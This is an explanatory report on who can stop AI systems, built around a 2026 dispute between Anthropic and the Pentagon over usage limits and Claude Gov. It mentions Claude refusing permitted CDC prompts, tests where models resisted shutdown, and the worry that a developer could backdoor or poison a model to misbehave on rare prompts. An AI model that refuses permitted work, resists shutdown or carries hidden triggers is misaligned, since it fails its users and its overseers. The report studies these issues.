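# Who controls the off-switch for AI: model developers or the governments that fund and deploy them

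## What an off-switch for AI is and who can hold one

An off-switch for AI is any means of stopping an AI model from running or stopping people from using it. Politicians and journalists mostly call it a "kill switch". The methods range from cutting the power in a data centre to closing one customer's account, and different parties control them. The company that trains a model is its developer, and whoever puts it to use, such as a bank, a military department or a defence contractor, is its deployer. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models. Governments deploy models and also hold legal power over the companies that develop them.

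In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. By September, members of Congress from both parties had introduced bills that would require developers to keep a means of shutting their products down, as *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* reported. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that picturing the off-switch as a red button hides most of the difficulty. A law on stopping AI has to settle who may stop a system, on what evidence, and whose judgement counts when the parties disagree.

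### Three powers under one name

Stopping a model altogether ends its output, either for everyone or for everyone at one customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced one such stop, in which the company disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with the June order.

A developer can forbid some uses of its model while leaving the model running. These limits usually appear in a usage policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do with the model. Anthropic makes versions of its model Claude, called Claude Gov, for US national security users. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy for the military's use of Claude allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but forbade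 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Withholding updates means that the developer supplies no later versions, but the customer keeps the one it has. A developer cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program; it has to train a new model to replace the old one. A customer without updates therefore keeps using a working model that slowly falls behind its rivals.

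A company can hold one of these powers and lack the others. The distinction blurred in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) demanded that Anthropic drop its last two restrictions on the use of its model and Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations, by which he was objecting to its refusal to allow certain uses. In a memorandum, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable the model during a war, which would require the power to shut it off.

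### Four ways of deploying a model

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of text and other data through a neural network while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the output. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Running a model on one's own or rented computers is called hosting. Most users never handle the weights. They send requests to a host over the internet and receive answers through an account that the host can close at any moment. Whoever runs the computers that hold the weights therefore has the physical power to stop the model.

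When a developer offers a model on its own service, the weights stay on its servers and it can shut the model off for all users within hours. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and the company pulled both models that night. Its other models and those of its competitors kept running. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

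Many customers instead reach a model through a commercial cloud, a business that rents out computing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a service called Bedrock, and copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS staff own and operate. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers have no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. AWS can suspend a customer's access to any model under the rules in its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A developer that wants to cut off a Bedrock customer presumably has to go through AWS. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls whoever has technical control of a switch its "intervention owner", and points out that this may not be the developer.

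An army or intelligence agency may want a copy of a model on a closed network, separate from the public internet. Once the developer delivers that copy, it can no longer control it. According to evidence that the Pentagon did not rebut in court, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model after it is deployed there, and cannot read the prompts. The government can shut down such a copy, and so can a contractor that runs the network for it. An agency may need longer to stop relying on a model than to switch it off. After President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days, while the Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove it.

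Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Each holder can switch off only its own copy, and can also delete the filters that came with the model or retrain it until it stops refusing requests. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that governments can still intervene, because running an open model at scale takes specialised computers, typically in centralised clusters that most people cannot afford. Governments would lose that opening if people could run models across loose networks of separately owned machines, which researchers are working to make possible. Open models also trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), so if one closed model is halted, a comparable one may be free to download within months.

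| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How fast | What keeps running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own service | The developer, by choice or under a government order | Within hours | The developer's other models, rivals' models, copies hosted elsewhere |
| Commercial cloud | The cloud company; the developer only through the cloud company | At once for the cloud company; otherwise as fast as it responds | The same model on other clouds and on the developer's service |
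| Closed government network | The government, or the contractor running the network | At once, though replacement may take months | The same model everywhere else |
| Openly published weights | Each holder, for its own copy | At once for one copy; no one can stop them all | Every other copy |

### Agents and the deployer's own switch

Stopping a model does not always stop the work it was doing. Many models now operate as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools. The law professor Thinh Nguyen explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, and can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the first. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee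 a stop, but this applies to the worst case, in which the harness is in an unknown place or spread over many computers. An ordinary business agent runs where its owner can find it, and it needs credentials, the digital keys that give it access to databases, email and the model itself. If the deployer revokes them, the harness may still run but can do very little.

Software companies sell off-switches for AI agents. In September 2026 Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, everything under a company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft advertises that a single command undoes any of this, so an operator who acts on a mere suspicion loses only seconds of work. Axios also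 quotes the company as saying that the order holds even if an agent tries to evade it.

MuleSoft's instructions for customers, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe a more limited switch. It blocks an agent's identity at the gateways through which the agent reaches a model, but only where the customer has installed the switch, so an agent with another route to a model would escape it. A person must also review the warning before the system quarantines anything. Revoking an agent's access can also take time. Okta, which sells login-management software, warns that disabling an agent stops it from getting new access tokens, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

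### The levers on each side

An off-switch for AI is of limited use without both a working mechanism and the authority to use it. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, legal authority was mostly what was missing in cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means.

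A developer's first means of control is to train the model to refuse certain requests. The model keeps this behaviour on any network, though someone who holds the weights can train it away. A developer can also add classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and can block them, but these depend on whoever hosts the model. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which cannot intervene and records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. Safeguards can also obstruct a government by accident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

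Closing an account cuts a user off quickly and completely, but it works only where the developer controls access. Contract terms can also cover systems the developer doesn't control, but they are harder to enforce. Anthropic, for example, had no technical way to enforce its usage policy inside the Pentagon and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. A developer can also refuse to sell a model or supply the next version, but this doesn't affect existing copies.

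A developer therefore has much more control over an ordinary customer than over a state. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

A government's levers come mostly from law and money, and some of them keep a model available against its developer's wishes:

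- As a large customer, a government can set the terms of sale. The Pentagon has asked for an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets it use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits from the developer.
- It can exclude a supplier. A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. One US statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), lets the defence secretary shut such a supplier out of contracts for national security systems.
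- It can demand an export licence, the permission a company needs before controlled technology may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Rozenshtein describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.
- The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry to serve national defence. Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use it to obtain Claude without restrictions, so here the government would be overriding a refusal and switching nothing off.
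- Safety statutes can require a stopping mechanism or authorise officials to order a stop. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or similar procedure. Perez found no American instrument written for AI that confers the power to halt a running system. A stalled bill in Congress would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).
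- Courts can order a company to stop, and can also strike down what the rest of the government has done. In August 2026 the federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under Section 3252 was unlawful.

### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

A very capable model might help someone attack a power grid, or might pursue aims its developer never intended, and somebody would then have to stop it fast. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need an emergency power to shut such a system down. It describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while the system remains inside data centres. Shutdown is harder if copies exist elsewhere or the system works against it. Perez reviews the theory that a sufficiently goal-directed system has a reason to resist shutdown, because staying on helps it achieve almost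 any goal. Researchers have produced such resistance in controlled tests of some frontier models.

Stopping too much is also dangerous. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a broader intervention causes more collateral disruption, and hospitals, banks and armies that depend on a model all suffer if it is shut down without good cause. Anyone with sole power to stop or direct a model that everyone else relies on can also threaten to do so. A developer could use that power to coerce a government, and a government could use it to deny the model to its critics or turn it on its own citizens with no one able to refuse. Each side in the Pentagon dispute has voiced one of these fears. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. Sharing the switch does not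 solve the problem. If any one of several holders can stop a model, a dangerous one is more likely to be caught in time, but each holder can also shut down a safe one. If all of them must agree to stop it, a single holder can keep a dangerous model running.

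## The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began as a renegotiation of terms the military had long accepted. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, according to the undisputed facts in the August 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Throughout this period, Anthropic banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency still granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

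Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work that August and read the contracts. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he recalled finding "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". By his account, one term forbade using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He set out to renegotiate with every company that supplied models.

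His position was weaker than that of most large customers because Claude was one of the few models available for classified work, through Amazon's top-secret cloud and the software of Palantir, a defence contractor. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders' shock at discovering this dependence. Michael later said he needed time to bring in other suppliers.

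### The demand and what Anthropic conceded

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The platform offers AI models to the department's three million personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which would also cover the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

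Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026. His memorandum on AI strategy, which Defense One (2026) quoted, required Michael to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days to every contract through which the department buys AI services. It also barred the department from using models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objectively truthful answers. From then on, Michael could not grant Anthropic a lasting exception without departing from Hegseth's order, though he kept exchanging draft contract language with Amodei until early March.

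### Anthropic's reasons for the two limits

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. In his public refusal of 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that current frontier models make too many mistakes for the job and lack the judgement of trained troops. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

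On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model could combine millions of them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and at massive scale. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic had less reason to expect that it could ever drop the surveillance limit than the limit on autonomous weapons, because more capable models would make mass surveillance easier, while more reliable ones would weaken the argument against autonomous weapons.

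Amodei presented both limits to Michael as engineering advice. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms. Anthropic also argued that giving up the limits would betray the purpose for which its founders created the company, and the Pentagon objected most to this kind of reason.

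### The Pentagon's reasons for refusing exceptions

A person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michael argued the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say over how the military uses AI. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that no company would "dictate the terms" of operational decisions. In a later podcast interview, transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that when the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer does not decide where it may fly.

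He also objected on practical grounds, telling Pirate Wires that nobody can predict every exception a department of three million people will need. CDR Salamander, a military blogger, compared Anthropic's terms with the national restrictions he had to plan around while serving in Kabul. In his example, a district might have 2,500 allied troops, of whom only 100 could take part in combat. Michael's example was Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield partly based in space, which would have about 90 seconds to identify and hit an incoming missile. No human could do that in time, so some of the work would have to be automatic.

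Officials dismissed the surveillance limit as unnecessary. They told CBS News that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that the Pentagon follows the law. Michael said that domestic surveillance was not his department's business. But the practice Amodei cited, buying personal data, is legal, and Michael defended the Pentagon's right to buy databases, pointing out that AI companies scrape the internet themselves. An all-lawful-uses clause would have let the Pentagon run Claude on such data. The two sides therefore disagreed not only about who should enforce the law, but also about whether Anthropic could forbid something the law permits.

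The comparison with aircraft works better against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. Manufacturers tell air forces how fast and how heavily loaded a plane can safely fly, and Anthropic's warning about reliability was similar. But an air force can choose to risk exceeding those figures if it needs to in a war, and the Pentagon wanted the same freedom with Claude.

### The emails and the missile question

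Amodei and Michael exchanged emails from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, which became public at the end of June 2026 through one of Anthropic's lawsuits (Constantin, *Anthropic*, 2026). The court found the emails consistently respectful. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". On 15 February Amodei began a reply by suggesting that the exchange of legal language had obscured some of Anthropic's intentions (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). The tone in public was much rougher, and by the end of February Michael had called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" (Fortune, 2026).

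The angriest disagreement was over a meeting on 4 December. Michael says he first described a swarm of hundreds of drones attacking a base while its personnel slept, and that Anthropic's team agreed to an exception for an AI-guided laser defence. He then asked about hypersonic missiles that would leave 90 seconds to respond. He says the team replied that there might be an exception for that too, but that the Pentagon should call Anthropic each time it needed one. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), an Anthropic spokesman called this account "patently false" and said every draft of the contract had allowed missile defence.

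Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his account, and he repeated its substance in a court declaration. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts may be partly accurate. Anthropic's drafts may have permitted missile defence while someone at the meeting suggested a phone call for cases the drafts did not cover. A commander would still have good reason to reject that arrangement, even though Anthropic had no technical means to block a use it had not approved.

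### The query about the Venezuela operation

US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife before dawn on 3 January 2026 (Rinehart, 2026, *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*). Press reports later indicated that the military had used Claude in the operation. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has disclosed what Claude did.

Afterwards an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role. According to Albergotti's sources, a senior Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) instead described reports that Anthropic had questioned the Pentagon directly. Michael called the episode the real "trigger point" in the talks. He accused Anthropic of seeking classified information and of implying that, if it disliked how the military used Claude, it might withdraw the software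 or add a guardrail that would stop an operation. Anthropic called this account false and said it had raised only routine technical matters with its partners.

Michael's declaration to the court was weaker than the account he gave in his interview. It cited a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor but identified no step that Anthropic had taken to stop the use in question. The court could not tell from the government's records whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Nobody disputes that, before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that operation. Michael wrote in March that the existing contract clearly permitted it. The episode is poor evidence that Anthropic's limits had obstructed a mission, though it may well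 have alarmed officials who depended on one supplier.

### The ultimatum of 24 February

Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth at the end of February. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had ever raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to sabotage.

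He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, anyone affiliated with the department and every other agency. Or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

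Amodei refused on 26 February and called the threats "inherently contradictory", since the Pentagon was treating his company as a security risk in one and Claude as essential to national security in the other. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein had made the same criticism a day earlier. The Pentagon could have answered that it depended on a supplier it distrusted, and so had reason to secure the product now and replace the supplier later. That defence is weaker if officials really feared sabotage, because forcing Anthropic to supply more models would have given it more chances to tamper with them.

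The two sides kept exchanging drafts until the deadline. Pentagon officials told CBS that they had agreed in principle to both restrictions. According to The Singju Post's transcript of his CBS interview, Amodei replied that the Pentagon's wording had only seemed to meet Anthropic's terms, because it contained qualifications such as "if the Pentagon deems it" appropriate. If the Pentagon could lift a limit on its own judgement, it would have had much the same freedom as under an all-lawful-uses clause.

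### Could the Defense Production Act have forced Anthropic to retrain Claude?

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Title I gives the president two powers over private companies. The first lets him require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. The government uses this power regularly, but it would not have helped here, because the Pentagon was not asking for faster delivery. The second, broader power lets him require companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Governments used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have barely tested it.

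The Act's reach depended on what the Pentagon demanded. It might have ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the usage policy. The government could then have argued that this was the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic could have answered that its limits were part of the service and that it sold no version of Claude without them. The regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was decisive, but that the president's broad power to set conditions arguably favoured the government.

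Dropping the contract terms would not have changed Claude's training, so the model might still have refused some requests. To prevent those refusals, the government would have had to order Anthropic to retrain it. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly authorise the government to demand products that a company does not make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's court of appeals, notes that some agencies have assumed they have this power, but argues that Congress should have stated it plainly. The government could have pointed to the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology, but the Supreme Court has grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes.

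The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to give the government such authority. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in other statutes, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. The Pentagon would therefore have started from a stronger position than the FBI. It would also have faced the new constitutional question of whether the First Amendment protects training a model as a form of expression. If it does, an order to remove Claude's refusals would force Anthropic to express values it rejects.

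Experts quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said that either demand would be unprecedented under the Act. The government had a fair chance of winning on the contract terms but a much worse chance on retraining. A retraining order would also have been awkward to carry out, because the Pentagon would have relied on Anthropic's own engineers to alter the model after saying that those engineers might corrupt it.

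The government never issued an order, so no court had to rule. If it had, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, since defiance carries criminal penalties, and asked a judge to suspend the order within days. Baker observes that a government can win concessions just by having such a power. Albergotti expected the Pentagon to make Anthropic comply this way, but Anthropic still refused.

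### The exclusion, from 27 February to 5 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted his order to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

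By then the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act, as Lawfare reported, but it still sought to compel Anthropic's cooperation. Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic had already offered to keep its models available for as long as a handover required. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* promised to challenge any designation in court and argued that Hegseth had no legal authority over what contractors did with Claude outside their Pentagon work.

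The formal decision came after the announcements. On 2 March Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk, and on 3 March Hegseth signed a determination under Section 3252. The determination was narrower than his post, covering only national security systems. Michael listed several reasons, including Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, the approval role he said it had sought in operations, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He later said on a podcast, Semafor reported, that he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model that carried Anthropic's "policy bias", but had no objection to Boeing using it for commercial jets.

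Anthropic received the designation letter on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". The same day, The Information published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump and had supported AI regulation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Semafor's sources said the leak spurred officials to carry out their threat. Hegseth had already signed the determination on 3 March, though the leak may have hardened officials' attitude.

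On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer issued the 180-day removal order, which also extended the ban to defence companies' contracts with the department. Amodei was still describing his recent conversations with the Pentagon as productive, but Michael replied on X that there was no active negotiation (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic sued on 9 March.

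## Whether Anthropic could switch off Claude inside Pentagon systems

Anthropic's lawsuits raised the factual question of whether an accusation by Michael was true. In his memorandum of 2 March, he had written that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation if the company felt that the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. He also warned that Claude might contain back doors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into a running system. With that kind of access, Anthropic could have stopped a tool that US forces were using in a war, but without it the company could only object to how Claude was used.

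### How Claude Gov reached the classified networks

Claude entered classified work through other companies' platforms. In late 2024 Anthropic made it available on a Palantir platform that could handle material up to "secret". Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to run inside classified systems. In March 2025 Anthropic followed with Claude Gov, a version trained to handle classified documents, which commercial Claude may refuse to work with. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Anthropic was the only original GenAI.mil supplier that also had models in the Pentagon's classified workflows.

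Analysts could use a new version of Claude Gov only after the Pentagon approved it. Anthropic trained the model and supplied it to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no further role in deployment. The cloud company and the Pentagon then tested the model's security and evaluated its behaviour. Evaluators gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, though it responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

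From then on, the running copy of Claude sat in a secure government environment on computers belonging to AWS, a cloud company, and users reached it through software from contractors such as Palantir. Both companies were closer to the running copy than Anthropic was. AWS could presumably have halted it, but doing so would have broken its own agreement with the government.

Updates had to take the same route, and AI News (2026) reported that Anthropic needed approval from both the government and AWS to supply one. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic had no access to change it between updates. The "drift" Michael had warned of, in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic fed new data into it, therefore could not happen between updates.

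### The sworn account and the August findings

Much of this comes from a sworn declaration that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave the court in March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable a running model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case in Washington, adds that the company cannot change a deployed model without the Pentagon's knowledge and consent.

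Ramasamy was defending his employer, so his word alone would not be conclusive. But the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems he was describing, and although nobody was better placed to find a back door, they produced no evidence of one. The government's lawyers even relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing for one of their arguments.

In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin treated his account as undisputed and found that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract.

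Claude Gov differs most from the commercial product in its monitoring. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, whereas Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read. If an officer had used Claude for something the contract forbade, the monitor might have recorded a high score, but Anthropic would have had to learn of the breach from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press. That fits what happened after the raid on Caracas, when an Anthropic employee who wanted to know about Claude's role had to ask Palantir.

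### How the government's claim changed

The government started with a broad claim. In its first court filing, on 17 March, it argued that giving Anthropic access to the Pentagon's "warfighting infrastructure" would create an "unacceptable risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. In a declaration dated the same day, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

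A week later, after Ramasamy's declaration, Michael submitted another declaration, leaving out that claim. The only risk he now described was in new versions of the model. He added that the Pentagon was auditing the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions. By the August ruling, the government had not claimed that the audit found any wrongdoing.

By summer the government had given up the idea that Anthropic could switch off Claude remotely. Its lawyers told the court that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. They argued instead that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic to supply honest models.

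Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, called this shift evidence that the original reasons were a pretext. The government had a partial answer, since officials should correct their position when they learn how a system works, and Emil Michael's first memorandum had already mentioned, as a lesser concern, that a supplier might hide a vulnerability in a new model. But the memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could disrupt Claude during an operation, and the Pentagon adopted the memorandum without first asking Anthropic whether it could do this. Two courts later weighed these facts very differently.

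### Refusals trained into the model

Anthropic still had some influence over what Claude did for the Pentagon. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, told both sides in its *Order* (2026) to explain whether and how the company could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic answered that, as a practical matter, it could do so only before the Pentagon put a model into operation.

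The main way Anthropic could block uses of Claude inside Pentagon systems is to train the model to refuse certain requests, since it would keep those refusals on any network. As an example, the government cited prompts that Claude refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyer James Harlow said that a guardrail had stopped the CDC from using Claude in a way it was allowed to. He said the Pentagon feared a similar failure when the lives of troops or civilians were at stake (Parloff, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026).

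The CDC was using the commercial model, with restrictions Anthropic had designed for the general public. Nothing in the court's record suggests that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. It is unclear from the ruling whether Claude's training or a separate classifier caused the refusals. On a classified network, only training could cause such refusals, because Claude Gov has no classifier that can block a request.

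A trained refusal differs from a switch mainly in timing. Someone with a switch can stop the model the same day they read about an operation. To block that operation through training, Anthropic would have had to foresee the kind of request involved, train a model to refuse it, and get that model past the Pentagon's testers before the operation began. Unless the company knew the mission's details in advance, the refusal would also apply to every similar request, including ones Anthropic had no wish to block.

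In one respect a trained refusal is worse for the military than an off-switch, because whoever holds the switch can turn the model back on. If a copy of Claude on a classified network wrongly refused an urgent request, Anthropic could not correct it remotely. Users might work around the refusal by rewording the prompt or doing the task another way, but a lasting fix would require a new model and another round of testing and approval. The Pentagon therefore had good reason to care about Claude's refusals even though Anthropic could not trigger them at will.

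### What a future update might contain

At the hearing, Harlow focused mostly on updates. He said the Pentagon needs the latest models, and each new one raises the question of whether the developer has slipped in another guardrail. He contrasted Claude with a rifle, which the army can take apart to check that the maker followed its specifications. Judge Lin asked whether a drone maker could do the same thing by hiding self-destruct software in a later shipment. Harlow replied that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot examine them as it examines hardware, or even ordinary software.

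Michael had said in a podcast interview that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to invent false answers on purpose or to ignore instructions (Fortune, 2026).

Testing cannot completely rule out tampering by the developer. Evaluators can try only a small share of the prompts a model will receive, and a developer might train it to misbehave only on a few rare ones. But the government offered the court no evidence that its own tests would miss such tampering. It also did not dispute that the Pentagon decides when to put a new Anthropic model into service. If officials distrusted the next Claude, they could keep the old one or switch to another supplier.

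Anthropic also argued that all frontier models are opaque, so opacity cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out one developer. It added that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the Pentagon's terms and kept its access, instead of arguing in public about two contract clauses. This second argument is persuasive about Anthropic's intentions in early 2026. It is a weaker guarantee for later years, because a company's leaders and its relations with the government can change, and the Pentagon would still be unable to interpret the model's weights.

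In a later declaration, Michael also argued that Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, citing the company's engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access to a deployed model, and that they would work under Pentagon supervision. An engineer with access might do damage, but the Pentagon could refuse to grant it.

### Refusing to supply the next model

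Anthropic could also have stopped supplying new models. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon relied on the company for regular updates to Claude. Without them, the Pentagon's copy could soon have fallen behind. Michael said in September that the leading developer changes every month, and maybe every week.

This threat works too slowly to have affected an operation already under way, and it gives a customer months to find another supplier. It is strongest when the customer has no alternative, which was roughly the Pentagon's position in classified work at the start of 2026. Anthropic did not use the threat. Amodei offered to help with a handover, and the company proposed contract language expressly giving up any veto over operations.

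### Claude in the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The military kept using Claude. In early March AI was helping US forces rapidly identify potential targets, and Fortune reported that Anthropic's models were still part of that work. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) found Claude still in use two weeks after Hegseth signed the designation.

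Anthropic had agreed to keep Claude available during the phase-out, so the war did not test whether the company could have switched Claude off. It did show that the Pentagon needed little from Anthropic day to day. US forces could use Claude in the war while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, and without telling the company what they were using it for.

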